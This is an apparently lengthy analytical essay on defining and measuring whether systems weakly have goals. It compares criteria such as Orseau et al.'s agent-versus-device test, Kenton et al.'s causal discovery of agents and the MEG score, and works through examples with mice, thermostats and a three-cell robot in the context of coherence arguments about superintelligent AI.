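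A thermostat might count as weakly having a goal, because its set point is a physical state that stands for a temperature, and turning the dial changes the temperature the room reaches. Flint calls this sort of property retargetability. For example, a small change to a robot's memory can make it move a vase to a different place, but no microscopic change to a ball will make it roll somewhere else. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes similar intervention-based tests to separate systems that merely appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that "genuinely store and stabilise goal information".

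People are a less certain case than thermostats. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah writes that many humans are goal-directed although "there is no goal baked into the brain" that they use to choose actions. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research that found brain activity in mice tracking progress through a task, which suggests an animal can reach a goal without explicitly representing it. They also imagine a mouse that searches for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. If its goal is cheese, that depends partly on something outside the mouse.

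Rajcic and Søgaard also worry that different systems could store the same goal in completely different ways. To test this, they trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a second program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The second program did no better than chance. This is only weak evidence that goals leave no trace inside a system, because the tasks were simple sorting problems with artificial data and, as Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge, the result may reflect the limits of the second program. But it does show that a goal can be hard to find inside a system even when the researcher put it there.

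A still stricter standard would depend on where the goal came from. *A Matter of Time* (2026) contrasts machines whose designers assign them a target with living things, whose most basic goal is to keep themselves in existence and arises from their own organisation. That standard would exclude the thermostat, the chess program and probably most AI. The distinction may be right for biology, but the worry about AI is that a machine will relentlessly pursue a target it was assigned.

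### Eight cases under seven bars

In the table, a dagger marks a verdict that a work discussed above gives for that kind of case. The other verdicts come from applying each definition to cases its proponents don't discuss, and some are debatable. In these examples, the rock is lying still, the chess program searches ahead, and the company is ordinary and has a settled strategy.

| | Does something | Outcomes affect decisions | Goal predicts new behaviour | Intentional stance is useful | Persistence and plasticity | Optimising system | Internal state represents goal |
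|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | yes | no | no | no | no | no† | no |
| Ball rolling into a bowl | yes | no | no | no | yes† | yes† | no |
| Thermostat | yes | unclear | in part | no | yes† | yes | yes |
| Bacterium | yes | unclear | in part | no | yes† | yes | no† |
| Chess program | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Expert system | yes | plausibly not† | no | no | no | no | no |
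| Person | yes | yes | yes† | yes | yes† | yes† | unclear† |
| Company | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes† | yes | unclear |

Several of the daggers need explaining. Lee and McShea say the ball shows both properties, although people are reluctant to call it goal-directed, and Nagel's extra condition would change that "yes" to a "no". Lee and McShea treat a house's heating and cooling system as goal-directed in the space of possible temperatures, and *Upper-directed systems* (McShea 2012) also lists thermostats among seemingly goal-directed systems. The "no" for the bacterium is based on Rajcic and Søgaard's remark that scientists have explained such organisms' behaviour without invoking representation. For the company, *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* names organisations, bacteria and people as systems that behave as if striving for some distant state, wherever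 they start.

If only a clear "yes" counts, all eight cases pass the first bar, three pass each of the next three bars, six pass each of the two after that, and two pass the last. The fraction ranges from 1 to 0.25, even though the systems are the same in every column. The eight cases are not a sample of anything, so these numbers only illustrate how the fraction depends on the bar.

The bars also can't be ranked cleanly from lenient to strict. The ball meets the bar for an optimising system but not the one for making decisions. The thermostat has an internal state for its goal, but it is unclear whether a person does. Only the chess program clearly meets every bar, though few people would call it the most purposeful of the eight.

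### Whether the phrase means anything yet

Ngo doubted that anyone knows what Grace's step from weak goals to strong ones means, which is a more basic objection than disputing where to draw the line. In his view, the missing piece was an account of what it means for a real agent to be a coherent maximiser, and a stronger argument that AI will become one wouldn't provide that account.

His comparison with health points in video games is also relevant to Grace's appeal to what is inside an agent. Someone could insist that health points are internal too, for example, that they are a tendency to die in a range of circumstances, but they still wouldn't have explained what health points are in a human body.

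In reply, Kokotajlo imagined a proof about triage. It would establish that doctors should give each patient a number, but also that people very probably die when their number reaches zero and that similar injuries lower different people's numbers by similar amounts. A bullet in the thigh, for example, might take five points off anyone's number.

Ngo answered that such a number would still be no guide to designing a liver, because it leaves out cells, tissues and metabolic pathways. He thought understanding goals likewise requires talking about concepts, instincts and desires, and their roles in thinking as a whole. Shimi wanted to restrict which utility functions count, and suggested building assumptions about cognition into the set of states and actions they are defined over. He expected this to be easier for making sense of behaviour than for building more capable systems. Ngo still thought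 utility functions were a poor tool for reasoning about advanced AI.

Counting systems with weak goals seems more like triage than like designing a liver, because it requires only a rough sorting, and people can sort patients before they understand metabolism. Predicting which of those systems will *reform* is more like designing a liver, because it depends on what happens inside an agent when its drives conflict. Ngo's objection therefore weakens the step from weak goals to strong ones more than it weakens the count. But it does affect the count if the people counting disagree about the easy cases, as they do about the ball in the bowl.

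### More than one scale

Grace pictured "roughly a gradient of goal directedness", with a force pulling things up the gradient. A commenter, A_Raybould, thought that a single scale from weak to strong was constraining the discussion. All organisms are strongly directed towards reproduction, in many different ways, and it isn't obvious that intelligent ones are more so. People usually pursue several goals that they can't maximise together, so they settle for less than the maximum of each. Obsession and addiction are strong forms of directedness, but they haven't come to dominate intelligent life.

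Lee and McShea's measurements give the objection some support. They measure persistence by counting moves. If G of an entity's N moves take it nearer the goal, and a randomly moving thing would make a proportion R of such moves, then

persistence = (G/N − R) / (1 − R).

An entity that moves at random scores 0, and one that always moves closer to the goal scores 1. The plasticity score is 1 divided by the slope of a plot of path length to the goal against starting distance. An entity that always goes straight to the goal scores 1, and wandering lowers the score.

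The researchers measured persistence and plasticity in *E. coli* in a narrow channel and in a person trying to find a heat source under a metal plate by touch. The bacteria's persistence was mostly around 0.04, which means that about 52 moves in 100 went the right way, since R was 0.5. The person's persistence was between 0.08 and 0.47 at most distances. The bacteria scored higher on plasticity, with 0.71 or 0.50 depending on where the researchers put the finishing line, while the person scored 0.18.

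Lee and McShea warn against concluding anything about bacteria and people from this, because the two settings were so different. They also decline to name a score above which a system has a goal, and their measures require the researcher to know beforehand where the goal is. They do conclude that persistence and plasticity are partly independent. A thought experiment supports the same conclusion without comparing such different settings. One person zigzags towards a goal, getting slightly nearer with almost every step but taking a very long route. Another mostly wanders at random but occasionally rushes straight towards it. The first is more persistent and the second more plastic, and it is hard to say which is more goal-directed.

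If there are two scales, any bar for weakly having a goal needs a rule for combining them. Requiring a minimum on both gives a smaller fraction of agents than requiring it on at least one. The effect of the coherence force also becomes less clear, since an agent could become more consistent about which outcomes it favours without getting better at reaching them from unfamiliar starting points.

### What a usable bar must do

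A usable criterion for weakly having a goal must exclude some systems, or the claim that superintelligent systems meet it is empty. It must be testable, so that two people who examine the same system will usually agree on whether it qualifies. It must also identify the condition that the coherence force acts on, because the next step in the argument is that anything meeting the criterion has reason to become an expected utility maximiser.

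Flint's definition does well on the first two criteria, since it excludes billiard balls and one can test it by pushing the system. It fails the third because the ball in the valley can't have conflicting preferences and loses nothing by its own standards, wherever it ends up. Persistence and plasticity also fail the third, since a thing can show both without having any preferences.

Shah's bar has the opposite problem. Grace describes a company that goes through three chief executives who disagree about everything, so one week it tries to expand into textiles and the next it tries to cut whatever is outside its central business. No single goal predicts what this company will do, so it fails the bar as Shah worded it. Yet it is the sort of agent the force should act on, because its efforts cancel out. Shah's bar is therefore closer to the strong condition than the weak one.

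A weaker version would suit the argument better. It would count a system if attributing a goal to it sometimes predicts what it will do in new circumstances better than ignoring the goal does. For example, an onlooker who knows that this week's chief executive wants to sell cloth can predict this week's orders. Combined with Grace's requirement that outcomes affect the system's decisions, this criterion excludes rocks and balls and includes conflicted agents. People can also test it, and researchers have proposed formal scores based on similar comparisons.

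Even this doesn't guarantee that there is anything to reform, since a thermostat with one set point has no conflict. But suppose someone sets a system to heat the house whenever it is below 22 degrees and to cool it whenever it is above 20. At 21 degrees the heater and the cooler both run, wasting electricity. The thermostat has no preference about electricity, but its owner does, and will change the settings. Grace expected a mismatch between a thing's behaviour and its maker's preferences to create much the same pressure to change as an agent's own preferences would. A bacterium drawn to both light and food might face a similar conflict and be unable to notice it, in which case any correction would have to come from competition with other bacteria.

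The third requirement also affects the arithmetic. The chance that a system strongly has goals is the fraction of systems that weakly have them multiplied by the chance that one of those comes to strongly have them. Suppose that two of the eight cases in the table came to strongly have goals, and that both were among the three whose decisions clearly depend on outcomes. If only those three count as weakly having goals, the product is 3/8 × 2/3 = 1/4. Flint's bar counts six, and the product is 6/8 × 2/6, which is also 1/4. But combining the fraction from Flint's bar with the chance from the stricter one gives 6/8 × 2/3 = 1/2, twice the right answer.

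## Testing whether one system meets the condition

To find out whether a system weakly has a goal, a tester has to predict its behaviour with and without assuming that it has the goal, then compare both predictions with what it does. Researchers have developed formal methods for this, or something close to it, mostly for simple creatures in simulated grids. The methods differ in what the tester must know beforehand and in whether they produce a probability, a yes or no, or a score.

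### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. They take a record of a system's observations and actions and compare two kinds of explanation for it. A device explanation is a rule that maps observations directly to actions, such as turning right at every wall. An agent explanation is a goal, such as reaching a blue balloon, from which the tester works out what the system should do, in this case take the shortest path to the balloon.

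The tester draws up a list of possible rules and a list of possible goals, and gives each entry a weight. Let D be the weighted average probability of the observed actions over all the rules, and A the same average over all the goals. If agents and devices were equally likely to begin with, Bayes's rule gives

P(agent | record) = A / (A + D).

Orseau and colleagues tried this with a triangle that moves around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. They allowed four goals, one for each balloon. A rule could depend only on the triangle's last move and what was in the square ahead, which still left about 10^14 possible rules. Both the goal and rule explanations allowed the triangle to make mistakes at some unknown rate.

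When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its moves were about 940 times more probable for an agent than for a device, so the probability that it was an agent was about 0.999. When it ran in circles or followed the walls, the probability rounded to 0. Random moves fit both explanations badly, and after 100 random steps, the probability that the triangle was an agent was 0.08.

Another run is relevant to the words "at least sometimes" in Grace's weak condition. The triangle started toward one balloon, then turned and went to another. If the tester assumed that an agent keeps one goal, these moves were about a trillion times more probable for a device than for an agent. They were hundreds of trillions of times more probable for an agent if the tester allowed its goals to change. A company that changes direction with each new chief executive would also pass only if the tester allowed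 for such changes.

Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat on the border between the two classes, because "heat the room when it is cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. They contrast it with a neural network from AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. The network's apparent goal, winning at Go, is much simpler to describe than its rule for choosing moves, which is a huge list of numbers. This favours calling the network an agent, even when it picks moves without searching ahead. It is less clear that a network used this way takes outcomes into account, as Grace's condition requires.

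The starting assumption that agents and devices are equally likely matters a great deal when counting agents, because the count is supposed to find the share of agents. If only one system in a hundred is an agent, the run to the magenta balloon gives a probability of being an agent of about 0.9 instead of 0.999. If a thousand systems all move at random and each gets a probability of 0.08, adding these up gives 80 agents when there are none. A tester could correct this by replacing the starting value of one half with the average result, 0.08, and calculating again. Each system's probability then drops to about 0.007, and further rounds bring it close to 0.

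With that correction, the method suits the probabilistic reading of the coherence force, because averaging the probabilities estimates the fraction of systems that weakly have goals.

A probability of 0.08 doesn't mean that a system has 8 per cent of a goal. In one run the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. This was still stronger evidence of an agent than the run in which the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, because the blue balloon was so much harder to reach.

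The choice of weights can also limit how strongly the evidence favours an agent. In an idealised version of the method, the list of rules contains every possible computer program, with more weight on shorter ones. For any goal, one of these programs works out what an agent with that goal would do and does it. This program is longer than the description of the goal by only a fixed amount, so no record, however long, can favour an agent by more than a fixed factor. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving less weight to programs that take a long time to run. But this can make everything look like an agent, so they would then give less weight to goals as well.

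### Changing what actions do

A tester can't always tell from a record of a system's behaviour whether it has a goal or produces a result by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock is ideal for reducing the flow of water, so a tester who looked only at what it does could mistake it for an agent. If someone then widens the pipe, the rock stays as it is, whereas a plumber would fetch a bigger one.

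Kenton and colleagues therefore define an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and chooses left or right. Because of some ice, it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

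0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose a researcher makes the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the way it chose only a quarter of the time. Choosing left now gives the 0.70 chance. A mouse that wants the cheese, and has had enough attempts to learn about the change, will switch to choosing left.

The researcher can also find out what the mouse wants by removing the effects of its position or its choice. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, a mouse that wants cheese will stop adjusting its choice to the ice, which means that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. If its choice no longer affects anything, it will also stop adjusting to where the cheese is, so it must have been adjusting before because of what its choices would bring about.

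To run the test, a researcher needs a list of variables, such as the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese, and the results of experiments that change how these variables depend on one another. An algorithm turns the results into a diagram showing which variables are decisions and which are the goals of those decisions. A system with no decisions in its diagram isn't an agent. The test gives a yes or a no for each system, so a tester can count the agents, but it wouldn't detect that an agent had become slightly more goal-directed.

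People pass this test, since they usually change what they do when they hear that their actions will have different consequences. A thermostat fails it, because if someone converts the heater into a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent.

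They say much the same about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process adapts when someone changes the environment, but the finished program generally doesn't, because its policy no longer changes. The fraction could therefore be near 0 if we count finished programs alone, and near 1 if we count them together with their training. However, some finished programs can read a description of their situation, and these might adapt to a change that someone tells them about, much as a person would.

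Including the makers fits Grace's argument, since they can also put pressure on a system to become coherent. But the goal may then belong to the makers rather than to the system, as it does when an owner corrects a badly set thermostat.

The test can miss an agent if the experiments don't change what it is best for the agent to do, or if the agent can't learn about the change. It can also find decisions where there are none. Kenton and colleagues prove that the diagram is fully correct only under further assumptions, including that every agent maximises expected utility in every situation the experiments create, which amounts to strongly having goals. The proof therefore doesn't cover agents with weak or conflicting goals, which are the most important ones to classify correctly in a count like this.

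The algorithm can even miscount the agents. In one of Kenton and colleagues' examples, a person and a robot both aim to satisfy the person's preferences, and the algorithm merges them into a single agent. Merging helpful assistants with their users in this way would leave agents out of the population before anyone tested whether they have goals.

### A score instead of a verdict

Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt, two of the researchers who worked on this test, later helped develop a measure of how goal-directed a system is. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. They object that the earlier test depends on which variables the researcher labels as mechanisms, meaning settings that determine how other variables behave. The algorithm finds an agent in a model of a mouse when these labels are included, but finds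 none in essentially the same model without them.

MEG measures how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. The difficulty is to say what an imperfect pursuer of the goal would do. For each level of success that is possible, MacDermott and colleagues find the most random policy that achieves it. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.) Such a policy assumes nothing about the system beyond how well it does. They then choose whichever of these policies predicts the system best. Let q be the probability this policy gives to the action the system takes, and n the number of actions available. Then

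MEG = Σ average of (ln q − ln(1/n)),

where the sum runs over all the system's decisions.

In their example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese to its left or right and moves towards it with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it a utility of −1. For this goal, the candidate policies all move towards the cheese with probability

e^β / (e^β + e^−β),

where β stands for how reliably the policy pursues the goal. The best predictor has β = ln 2, which makes this probability 0.8. It gives probability 0.8 to what the mouse does four times in five, and 0.2 to what it does the rest of the time, so the average of ln q is

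0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.

A random guess gives each direction a probability of one half, and ln 0.5 is −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese is perfectly predictable and scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, while one that moves at random scores 0. The same formula gives the other scores in the table.

| Probability of moving towards the cheese | MEG | Share of the maximum |
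|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.19 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0.19 | 28% |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 53% |
| 1 | 0.69 | 100% |

The table is symmetrical because a mouse that reliably avoids the cheese is as predictable as one that reliably seeks it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely it is that a policy's performance is an accident. They note that the score could be made negative whenever a policy does worse than chance. The unsigned score seems right for counting systems that weakly have goals, because avoiding cheese is a goal too. Someone who wants to know whether a system is trying to help or harm people would need the signed score.

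### Comparing scores between systems

The highest possible MEG is the sum of ln n over all of a system's decisions, where n is the number of options at each decision, so it grows with the number of decisions and the number of options. It is 0.69 for one choice between two directions and 6.93 for ten such choices.

Suppose a mouse makes ten of these choices, with the cheese in a new place each time, and always has a 0.8 probability of moving towards it. It scores 1.93. A mouse that makes a single choice and is certain to move towards the cheese scores only 0.69. If a tester set the threshold for weakly having a goal at 1, only the first mouse would qualify, even though it is the less reliable of the two. MacDermott and colleagues explain that MEG measures the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one, and a larger problem gives more opportunity to see such evidence.

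One remedy is to divide each score by its maximum. Both mice with a success rate of 0.8 then score 28 per cent, and the perfect mouse scores 100 per cent. This works well only when each step has one best action. If a mouse can go in four directions and two of them lead to cheese, knowing its goal still leaves two equally likely moves. Even a mouse that always gets the cheese then scores 0.69 out of a possible 1.39, or 50 per cent, so a threshold of 60 per cent would exclude every mouse in this situation.

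A rescaled MEG suits the partial reading of the coherence force because it measures gradual change. If a mouse resolved its conflicting urges and began to choose the cheese nine times in ten instead of eight, its score would rise from 28 to 53 per cent of the maximum. The probability that the mouse is an agent could be close to 1 both before and after, and so would hardly show the change. But an average MEG doesn't show how many systems have any goal at all. To find that number, the tester has to choose a threshold and count the systems above it.

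MEG also depends on what the goals can be about. If the tester allows utility functions like Shah's, which reward exactly the actions a policy takes, every policy without randomness gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals about something other than the system's own actions, such as where a mouse ends up. For the same reason, they think measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would reveal little.

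### Mice without cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard base part of their case against objective measurement on variations of the MEG mouse. In one, the grid contains no cheese, so every strategy for finding cheese is equally good, and a mouse looking for cheese can't be distinguished from one wandering at random. In another, a stone that can't move replaces the mouse, and its only possible behaviour is trivially the best one. They worry that under a careless definition, any system would count as goal-directed towards anything it can't influence.

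MacDermott and colleagues address this worry by proving that a system's MEG for a goal is 0 if its decisions can't affect whether the goal is met. All policies then have the same expected utility, so the most random policy that achieves it is random guessing, and knowing the goal doesn't help to predict the system's decisions. The stone and the mouse without cheese both score 0.

Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get in these cases, so it doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. This seems right. The score of 0 keeps a tester from attributing a goal without evidence, but a mouse searching for cheese in an empty grid gets the same score as a mouse with no interest in cheese. The lifelong seeker of the Holy Grail would also score 0 for the goal of finding it. The tester has to put the mice somewhere with cheese to tell them apart.

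In a third variation, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls into it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say that whether MacDermott and colleagues' result covers this case depends on what it means to affect a goal. If the goal is only to end up in the black hole, MEG is 0 by definition, because every policy achieves the goal equally well. But if a tester included the route in the goal, a mouse that always goes left could score 0.69. The mathematics doesn't determine which description of the goal is correct.

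A tester also has to choose how finely to describe a goal, and the no-influence result has no bearing on that choice. A mouse that heads for a piece of cheese may want that particular piece or any cheese, and it may want to eat now or have something for later. Rajcic and Søgaard make the general point that when one goal is to make several statements true, and another is to make those statements and one more true, it is often hard to tell which goal a system is pursuing.

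This difficulty appears in MacDermott and colleagues' own experiments. They used CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid in which an agent tries to reach a goal region without going over a cliff, and calculated an optimal policy for each region length from one to four squares. The optimal policy scored 37.8 for its own goal when the region had one square but 18.9 when it had four, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it.

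The researchers searched for the goal that best explained the policy they had calculated for the four-square region, and the score was 35.4. The policy always headed for the nearest squares, so a goal covering only those squares explained it better than the true goal did. The policy would therefore meet a threshold of 25 under the narrower goal but not under the true one.

Uncertainty about which description is right matters less when testing only whether a system has some goal, because the tester can try many descriptions and take the highest score. But predicting what the system will do in an unfamiliar place requires knowing which description is right.

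Rajcic and Søgaard raise a further problem about systems that respond to each other. If two mice compete for one piece of cheese, each has to consider what the other will do, including whether it is bluffing. The methods they discuss for finding the best strategies in such cases need exponentially growing amounts of computing. They still accept that these scores may be useful tools, as long as people state the assumptions behind them and use them where those assumptions fit.

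### Choosing a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that the observer's choices affect much more than the goal. On the account they use, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They call the choices needed to judge these four properties a reference frame.

The physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick illustrates the choice of boundary, since the stick could be counted as part of the person or part of the surroundings. An observer also has to choose which variables to include in a causal model to decide whether a system is the source of an action, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledged about their own test. Whether a program adapts depends on what kind of change counts. A program that always makes the same move in the same position adapts if any change of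 move counts, but not if only a change in its rule counts.

A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees behaves as if that were its goal, and a rock behaves as if it wanted to convince everyone that it is a rock. Some principle has to separate these from meaningful goals. Abel and colleagues list maximum entropy, the principle MEG relies on, among those researchers have used to do this. So using MEG still involves choosing a frame.

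Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. They make a good case that a tester has to choose a frame. Their claim that the choice is arbitrary is harder to accept in general, because a test's purpose can make some frames better than others. The purpose here is to find systems that have reason to become more consistent, which favours drawing the boundary around whatever loses something when its preferences conflict and can do something about it. For a badly set thermostat, this would include the owner who pays for the electricity.

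A tester can also check how much the choice of frame matters by applying one frame to every system in the population, then repeating the count with another reasonable frame. If the fraction changes from, say, 0.60 to 0.55, the choice makes little difference to arguments about AI. If it changes from 0.60 to 0.05, the fraction depends more on the frame than on the systems, and a single number would be misleading.

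### How a test can give the wrong answer

A tester can easily overlook a system's actual goal. Orseau and colleagues allowed only four goals, all of them balloons, so the triangle that followed the walls could not count as an agent that wants to avoid walls. They admit that this description is tempting but think the simple rule of turning at each wall makes it unnecessary. MEG may also give a misleadingly low score to a system that is strongly directed towards something nobody thought to measure.

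Searching a large class of goals reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. For the one-square region in CliffWorld, the search reached an average score of 34.3, but the true goal scored 37.8. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their search isn't guaranteed to find the best goal, so its result is generally a lower bound.

Even with the right goal on the list, a test may include too few situations to detect it. If the cheese is always on the right, a mouse that seeks cheese and a mouse that always turns right behave identically. This error can affect MEG because it measures how well a goal predicts behaviour only in the situations the system meets. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move and then spend their time in different parts of the grid. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that experiments of the kind Kenton and colleagues describe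 might separate true goals from ones that only happen to fit the behaviour.

Very simple situations are also a problem for Orseau and colleagues' method. Kenton and colleagues point out that when a system makes only one choice between two options, a description of what it did is already so short that stating a goal can't shorten it. Larger settings raise other problems. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, which proposes a ratio of probabilities as a measure that is easier to compute, notes that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grids. To use MEG, researchers must be able to run different policies in the system's environment, and the method may take too much computing when the environment is complex.

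However, a tester doesn't always have to watch a system for long. Suppose the system's choices today can affect the state of the world next week only through the state of the world tomorrow. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the system's MEG for tomorrow's state is then at least as high as its MEG for next week's state, if each is measured using the best-fitting goal. If the system has a goal for next week, a tester should therefore be able to find evidence of it tomorrow.

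Finally, a system may have a goal and be bad at achieving it. Orseau and colleagues' method allowed for some clumsiness, as the long route to the blue balloon showed. But in CliffWorld, a policy that acted at random about a tenth of the time had a MEG score of only 2.4 for the environment's own goal, compared with 37.8 for the optimal policy. This is probably because MEG's predictions treat serious mistakes as rarer than minor ones, whereas a random step is as likely to go over the cliff as anywhere else. Searching for a better-fitting goal raised the policy's score to 26.1, so its behaviour was far from aimless.

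A count of weak goals may leave out systems that are trying and failing. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a possible remedy from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who compare what a system achieves with what its abilities would allow.

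## Choosing which agents to count and how to weight them

In her exchange with Shah, Grace referred to both "any kind of agent" and "existing things". The agents that could exist and the things that do exist are different populations, and weak goals might be rare in one and common in the other. Calculating a fraction also requires a weighting, which is a rule for how much each member counts. For example, ten million copies of a spam filter might count as ten million systems or as one.

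### What "any kind of agent" could mean

The definition of "agent" can determine the fraction in advance. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that adapts its policy to the effects of its actions, and it is hard to think of such a system that doesn't weakly have goals. If we counted only agents in that sense, the fraction would be close to one, however rare such agents were. We therefore have to define the population without mentioning goals, for example as all the programs a company sells or all the policies a robot could follow.

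Possible policies are the natural population for Shah's claim about entailment. They are also the easiest to count exactly if the robot can face only a few situations.

Possible minds are much harder to count. Counting them requires a definition of a mind, and there are presumably infinitely many, so the fraction that have goals may depend on the order in which they are listed. For example, half of the whole numbers are even when listed in the usual order, but only about a third are when each even number follows two odd ones (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on), even though both lists contain the same numbers. The claim that most possible minds have goals is therefore incomplete without a rule for weighting them.

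Among things that exist now, the fraction with goals depends almost entirely on what counts as having a goal. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* points out that every object in the universe maximises some utility function written to fit what it brings about, so the fraction is one if maximising such a function counts. If the definition excludes rocks, the fraction is near zero, because there are so many rocks. Neither number helps predict what a superintelligent system would be like.

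AI systems in use are a more relevant population, but it isn't obvious what counts as one system. The same language model might answer questions in a chat program and choose the next step in a program that books flights. We could count this as one network, two products, or perhaps millions of separate conversations. The choice matters because the booking program might weakly have goals even if the chat program doesn't.

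The argument about superintelligence concerns systems that people are likely to build. Since nobody can examine these yet, each possible design has to be weighted by its probability. Suppose someone thinks the first superintelligent system has a 0.7 chance of being a planner with goals and a 0.3 chance of being an expert system without any. Their fraction is 0.7, whereas counting the two designs equally would give 0.5.

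### Designs, copies and influence

Weighting matters even when everyone agrees which systems have goals. In an invented example, a town uses four kinds of program, and the two kinds that plan ahead count as weakly having goals.

| Program | Weakly has goals | Copies running | Money its decisions move each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | no | 8,000 | $1,000 |
| Translator | no | 1,500 | $4,000 |
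| Delivery planner | yes | 490 | $15,000 |
| Trading program | yes | 10 | $80,000 |

Half of the designs weakly have goals, but only 500 of the 10,000 running copies do. The fraction is therefore 0.05 if we count copies, and 0.95 if we weight them by the money they move.

Each of these suits a different question. Someone who picks a running program at random has a 5 per cent chance of finding one with goals. The 95 per cent matters more to someone worried about the town's economy. Counting designs is probably the best way to estimate whether the next program will have goals, because 8,000 identical spam filters give no more evidence about a new program than one does.

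Weighting by influence also has a drawback. If programs with goals tend to gain influence because they pursue goals, then a large influence-weighted fraction partly reflects that tendency. Multiplying that fraction by a further factor for how effectively systems with goals gain influence would count the effect twice.

### A complete count in three cells

In a small enough world, we can count every policy. For example, a robot might move along a row of three cells, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right. In each cell it moves left (L) or right (R), and if it moves into a wall, it stays where it is. A policy gives one move for each cell, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 policies. Under the policy RLL, the robot moves right in cell 1 and left in cells 2 and 3.

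After each move, the robot gets the reward for the cell it is now in. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, the discount, so later rewards count for less. A reward of 1 at every step is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. A policy is optimal if no other policy does better from any starting cell.

If utility can depend on whole histories, Shah's construction makes all eight policies optimal for something. The fraction is 1.

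Suppose instead that a goal must be a reward attached to cells. This definition still needs a restriction, because every policy is optimal if all three cells have the same reward. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) defines goals through rewards on states and requires only that at least two states have different rewards. Under that rule, six of the eight policies qualify, all except LRL and RLR.

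LRL stays in cell 1 if it starts there, and otherwise alternates between cells 2 and 3. Let V1, V2 and V3 be its total discounted reward from each starting cell. LRL is optimal only if no other move would give it more reward. Moving right from cell 1 would take it to cell 2, just as its move from cell 3 does, so it would get V3. V1 must therefore be at least V3. Staying in cell 3 would give it V2, so V3 must be at least V2. Moving left from cell 2 would give it V1, so V2 must be at least V1. All three values must then be equal, which is possible only if every cell gives the same reward. The same argument applies to RLR with left and right swapped.

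A stricter rule would allow only rewards that are positive on one cell and zero on the others. Four policies are optimal for at least one such reward. LLL is optimal when the reward is on cell 1, and RRR when it is on cell 3. If the reward is on cell 2, the robot can't stay there, so it does best to step out on either side and come straight back, as RLL and RRL do. The same 2026 paper distinguishes an optimal policy from a *uniquely* optimal one, which is strictly better than every other policy. RLL and RRL tie, so only LLL and RRR are uniquely optimal for a reward on one cell.

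The fraction is thus 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, depending on the bar.

The fraction also depends on the size of the world. In a longer row, the policies that suit a reward on one cell are those that move right up to some point and left after it, including those that always move left or always move right. With n cells, there are n + 1 such policies out of 2^n. That is 11 out of 1,024, or about 1 per cent, for ten cells, and 21 out of about a million for twenty. The test for having a goal is the same in both cases, but the longer row has many more policies that fail it, and this rule counts every policy equally.

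The number of policies grows even faster when they can depend on the past. If the robot in the three cells could use its whole history to choose each move, a run of just three moves would allow 2^21 policies, about two million.

### Drawing rewards at random

The count so far treats a policy as having a goal or not having one. Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera, in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, give each policy a score that depends on how many reward functions it suits. They imagine two ways of producing a policy. In one, someone picks a policy at random, with all policies equally likely. In the other, someone picks a reward function at random and then takes a policy that is optimal for it. The score is

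G = P(policy | random rewards) / P(policy | random policies).

A policy with G = 2 is twice as likely to turn up when someone draws rewards as when someone draws policies.

With the three cells, every policy has probability 1/8 in the denominator. For the numerator, suppose each cell's reward is an independent random number, with all values in the same range equally likely. Each cell then has a 1/3 chance of having the highest reward.

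If cell 2 has the highest reward, the robot should go back and forth between cell 2 and whichever neighbour has the higher reward. That gives RLL or RRL, each with probability 1/6.

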